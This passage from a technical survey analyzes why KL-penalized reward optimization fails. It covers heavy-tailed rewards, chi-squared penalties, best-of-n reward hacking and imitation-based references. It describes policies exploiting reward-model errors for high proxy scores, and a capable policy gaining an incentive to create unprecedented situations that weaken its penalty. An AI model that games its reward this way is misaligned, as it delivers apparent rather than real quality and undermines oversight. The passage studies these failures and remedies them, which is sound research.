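If the opponent stays within this limit, the policy's mean reward after the change is at least E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), which is the policy's value on the original objective. This follows because the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = Δ/β gives E_π[Δ]/β ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)], and the limit makes the last term zero or negative.

The worst change is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the policy's implicit reward. When π is the tilted policy, subtracting Δ leaves every response with the same reward, β log Z. In the running example at β = 1, the opponent lowers the reward of C by 1.23 and of B by 0.23, and raises that of A by 0.77, so all three end up at 0.77. The tilted policy has the highest guaranteed reward against this opponent because the guaranteed reward equals the objective that the tilted policy maximizes.

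The limit also rules out some ordinary errors. An opponent who leaves A and B unchanged cannot lower C at all, because any decrease would push the sum above 1. But if the reward model overrates only C, whose true reward is 1 instead of 2, the tilted policy gets 0.72, less than the guaranteed 0.77. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the opponent has to balance decreases with increases elsewhere. A reward model's errors need not balance this way, so the guarantee may not cover the actual error.

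### When the reward has a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, exp(t x) P(r > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws have this property, unlike normal distributions.

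Suppose a response from the reference has a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. We change the policy only by making rewards above some high threshold more common:

| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | 150,000 |

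The expected reward rises without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. As the threshold for an extreme reward rises, the rewards above it grow in proportion, but the KL divergence from producing them at a fixed rate grows only with the threshold's logarithm. The policy can therefore produce them less and less often and still increase its expected reward.

If the extreme scores are errors, this policy is useless. In the last row, at most one answer in 10,000 has changed, so the average quality is almost the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is not heavy-tailed under the reference, its mean under the policy approaches its mean under the reference as the divergence goes to zero.

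With a heavy-tailed reward, the closed-form optimal policy doesn't exist either. Its normalizer Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so Z is at least exp(x/β) P(r > x) for every x. This lower bound grows without limit as x increases, however large β is, so Z is infinite and the objective has no finite maximum.

Training may not produce one of these low-divergence policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case true quality might also improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and when the proxy reward is already huge, it can do this while staying near the target by giving up quality on ordinary answers.

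### When errors are light-tailed and independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a proxy reward V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an error. Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed under the reference policy, V has no upper limit, and V + X has a continuous distribution. Then the mean true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

When Z is finite for every β, the optimal policy reweights the reference policy by a factor proportional to exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the distribution of V changes exactly as it would without the error at the same β. The error still reduces the gain in true reward at a given divergence, because some of the divergence comes from raising X. If V and X are both normal with the same variance, the gain is 71 percent of what it would be with a perfect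 reward at the same divergence.

The error must be independent of the true reward V, and averaging zero at every value of V is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V is normal with variance 1, and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. If we keep only responses above a proxy threshold and raise that threshold, the mean of V approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because responses with V near 1 need smaller errors to pass the threshold. In either case, the true reward stops rising while the proxy reward keeps growing.

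They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they searched directly for token sequences with high scores. Giving the best sequence they found as 1 percent of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead keep only the top one in 630,000 of the chat model's own responses.

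So heavy tails don't seem to explain the failures of these models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The drop in true reward in the overoptimization experiments needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward depend on the quality of the response.

They also acknowledge that the heavy-tail result is limited by caps on response length, which bound the reward and so keep Z finite. An optimal policy then exists, but if the bound is large, it can still exploit errors in the proxy reward. Suppose one response has a proxy reward of 1,000 and a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, and all others have rewards near zero. At β = 10, always giving that response yields a reward of 1,000 and a KL penalty of 207, so the optimal policy gives it almost every time.

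Clipping the reward to a modest range prevents this, and is the right remedy when extreme scores are mistakes, but not when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward would no longer reflect the full size of huge gains or losses if we clipped its profits.

### Why a penalty on ratios works better

Heavy tails are an extreme case of a more general weakness. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference's responses carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

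E_π[|e|] ≤ √C(π) × √E_ref[e²], where C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of the responses it gives. It is 1 for the reference. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same factor, so large values add much less to it. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, the divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.005 nats, while C(π) rises from 10⁵ to 10¹⁹. So even if a reward model is accurate on the reference's responses, we can infer almost nothing about its accuracy on the responses of those policies.

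Huang and colleagues propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) max(0, (r(y) − Λ)/β),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward now multiplies the reference probability by a linear factor instead of an exponential one. In the running example at β = 1, A, B and C get probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 under the KL penalty.

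This penalty also prevents the unlimited gains of the heavy-tail example, as long as the proxy reward has a finite variance σ² under the reference. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, no policy can raise the mean proxy reward by more than σ√(C(π) − 1), and the penalty exceeds this bound when C(π) is large enough. The objective therefore has a finite maximum, but the policy that reaches it may still have no higher true quality than the reference.

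The linear factor can be zero, so the policy may drop some responses entirely. We then can't recover their rewards from the policy, as DPO needs to do. Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL penalty back, with the same β. The reward then satisfies

r(y) = β [π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] + constant,

and the constant cancels between two responses as before. Their method, χPO, is therefore DPO with the ratio added to each log ratio in the loss, plus a limit on how large the difference between two responses can become. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 11, while the KL penalty alone allows up to 22,000.

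### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can come within ε of the true reward of any policy π, with a number of comparisons roughly proportional to C(π)/ε². The guarantee is useful only for policies that the reference covers well, but it holds however badly the reference covers the rest. DPO and PPO need good coverage of every policy the model might learn, because any of them could look best by mistake.

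One of their examples has four responses and n comparisons. With n = 1,000, the reference policy gives a safe response, with true reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have a probability of 0.0005. The fourth response also has reward 0 and takes up the remaining probability. About 13 percent of datasets contain neither rare response, so nothing in them indicates which one is good. Suppose the reward model swaps the two rare responses' rewards, and β = 0.05. DPO then gives the bad rare response 96 percent of the time, and its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. χPO gives the bad rare response about 0.5 percent of the time, and its average reward is almost 0.5.

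The choice of β in this example makes DPO look worse than it is. At β = 0.15, DPO would earn about 0.47. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no value of β fixes DPO's problem in general.

Their experiment fits this reading. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
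|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

When each method uses its best setting, the difference between them is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it degrades less at bad settings, partly because it adds a second term at the same β, which makes the penalty stronger.

The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the optimal policy, and the best β depends on the coverage of a policy we don't know in advance. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the reward, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no algorithm can rely on the coverage of a single good policy.

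### Is best-of-n statistically suboptimal?

Best-of-n sampling has no penalty to adjust, but it limits the ratio because it never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of n. If no two responses have the same reward, its coverage coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. At n = 1,000, the KL divergence is only 5.9 nats, but the reward model's average error on the selected responses could be 22 times its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. Raising n can therefore lead to overoptimization, also called reward hacking.

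Whether this makes best-of-n a poor method depends on how we measure quality. In a 2025 analysis, Huang and others measured expected true reward. They found best-of-n suboptimal even with the best choice of n, and recommended selecting responses with a chi-squared penalty instead. Sriraman and Block responded by proving that best-of-n is near-optimal for win rate. For win rate, the loss from reward hacking is at most about nε, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the rate at which the proxy and true rewards disagree about pairs of responses from the reference. A smaller n reduces this loss but makes it less likely that any of the n responses is very good.

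The two conclusions are compatible. The earlier proof used cases where the reward model is badly wrong about a few rare responses. Such responses can change the mean true reward a lot, but they change the win rate very little because they affect few comparisons. When rewards are pass/fail, the two measures agree and best-of-n is optimal by both.

Win rate seems a reasonable measure for ordinary chat, where people only say which answer they prefer. It is a bad measure of safety, because if one answer in 100 does serious harm, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however serious the harm. The earlier analysis is better suited to safety, even if its numerical reward is artificial.

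Sriraman and Block also offer a remedy for reward hacking at large n. Instead of returning the top response, their method picks one at random from the top 1/M of the batch. With M = 100 and a large batch, the proxy win rate is about 99.5 percent and the divergence stays near 4.6 nats, however many responses we draw. The loss from reward hacking then depends on M, not n. They prove that the chi-squared method can do far worse than theirs on win rate. However, choosing M is no easier than choosing n.

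### Adapting to the scores or to the truth

Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) choose between the two penalties separately for each prompt. They scale proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate a number κ, which is larger when more responses score near the maximum. In their model, a response scores within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). At κ = 3, 46 percent of responses score above 0.9, while at κ = 0.2 only one in 100,000 does. They call the first case heavy-tailed, but not in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because every reward here is bounded.

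When high scores are rare, their theory favors the exponential weights of the KL penalty, which are better at picking out the few top responses. When high scores are common, it favors the linear weights of the chi-squared penalty, because there is less to gain from aggressive selection. A parameter α moves between the two, and the weight of a response is

[1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α − 1)).

At β = 0.1, a response with the top score gets 22,000 times the weight of one with a score of zero as α approaches 1, 36 times at α = 1.5, and 11 times at α = 2.

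Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples per prompt. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while the chi-squared method's accuracy leveled off early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method without the decline seen in best-of-n, and did similarly well on a test of human preferences. One weakness is that κ describes the scores and not their errors, and a prompt may have many high scores either because the reward model is easily fooled or because the question is easy and most answers are right. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

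A more direct approach is to check the proxy against the truth on a few prompts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, generalize the tilted policy to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^a exp(b r(y)),

where b plays the role of 1/β and a controls how much the reference's own preferences count. They extend this to several language models and reward models, each with its own weight, and choose the weights that give the highest true reward on a small calibration set. The weights can be negative. If high proxy scores tend to go with wrong answers, calibration can reverse the proxy's influence, which no choice of positive β can do.

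Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which each model evaluates questions with two possible answers, and its log odds for the correct answer are normally distributed. If these log odds have a mean and standard deviation of 1, a single model is right 84 percent of the time. Four independent models together are right 98 percent of the time, but four models with a correlation of 0.5 are right only 90 percent of the time, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 92 percent. Reward models trained on the same human judgments are likely to be strongly correlated. Calibration also needs true rewards for some responses, which are easy to get in mathematics but hard to get for the open-ended tasks where reward hacking is most worrying.

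### When the reference only imitates people

In their 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell questioned the assumption made so far that the reference policy is trustworthy and only needs improvement. A language model's reference policy usually predicts what people would write. A good predictor assigns some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take, because its finite data can't rule those actions out.

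The difference matters because the penalty depends on the imitator's predictions, not on what the demonstrators would actually do. Suppose the demonstrators would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes it has an infinite divergence from the demonstrators but a divergence of only 13.8 nats from the imitator. At β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.14 units of reward. Unfamiliar situations make this worse. Once something unprecedented has happened, the imitator can't reliably predict what people would do next, so it spreads its probability widely and further departures add little to the penalty. A capable policy could therefore have an incentive to create such situations.

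The best reply is a bound on how likely the tilted policy can make any kind of conduct. If rewards span a range R and the imitator gives the conduct a total probability of ε, the tilted policy gives it at most ε exp(R/β). With R = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻¹², this is about 2 in 100 million. A bounded reward and a fairly strong penalty can keep the conduct very rare, provided that the imitator gives it an extremely low probability. Cohen and co-authors acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure they describe.

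The reply is weaker for long tasks in new settings, where ε may not be small and nobody can measure it. The formula also gives no protection at β = 0.01, where exp(R/β) is about 10⁴³. The combined penalty of Huang and colleagues would do better, since it limits the probability of the conduct to ε(1 + R/β), or about 1 in 10,000 when ε is one in a million. But it too can only make the conduct rare, and ruling it out requires a reference that gives it zero probability. Cohen and co-authors propose a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the demonstrators, and asks for help when those models' predictions differ.
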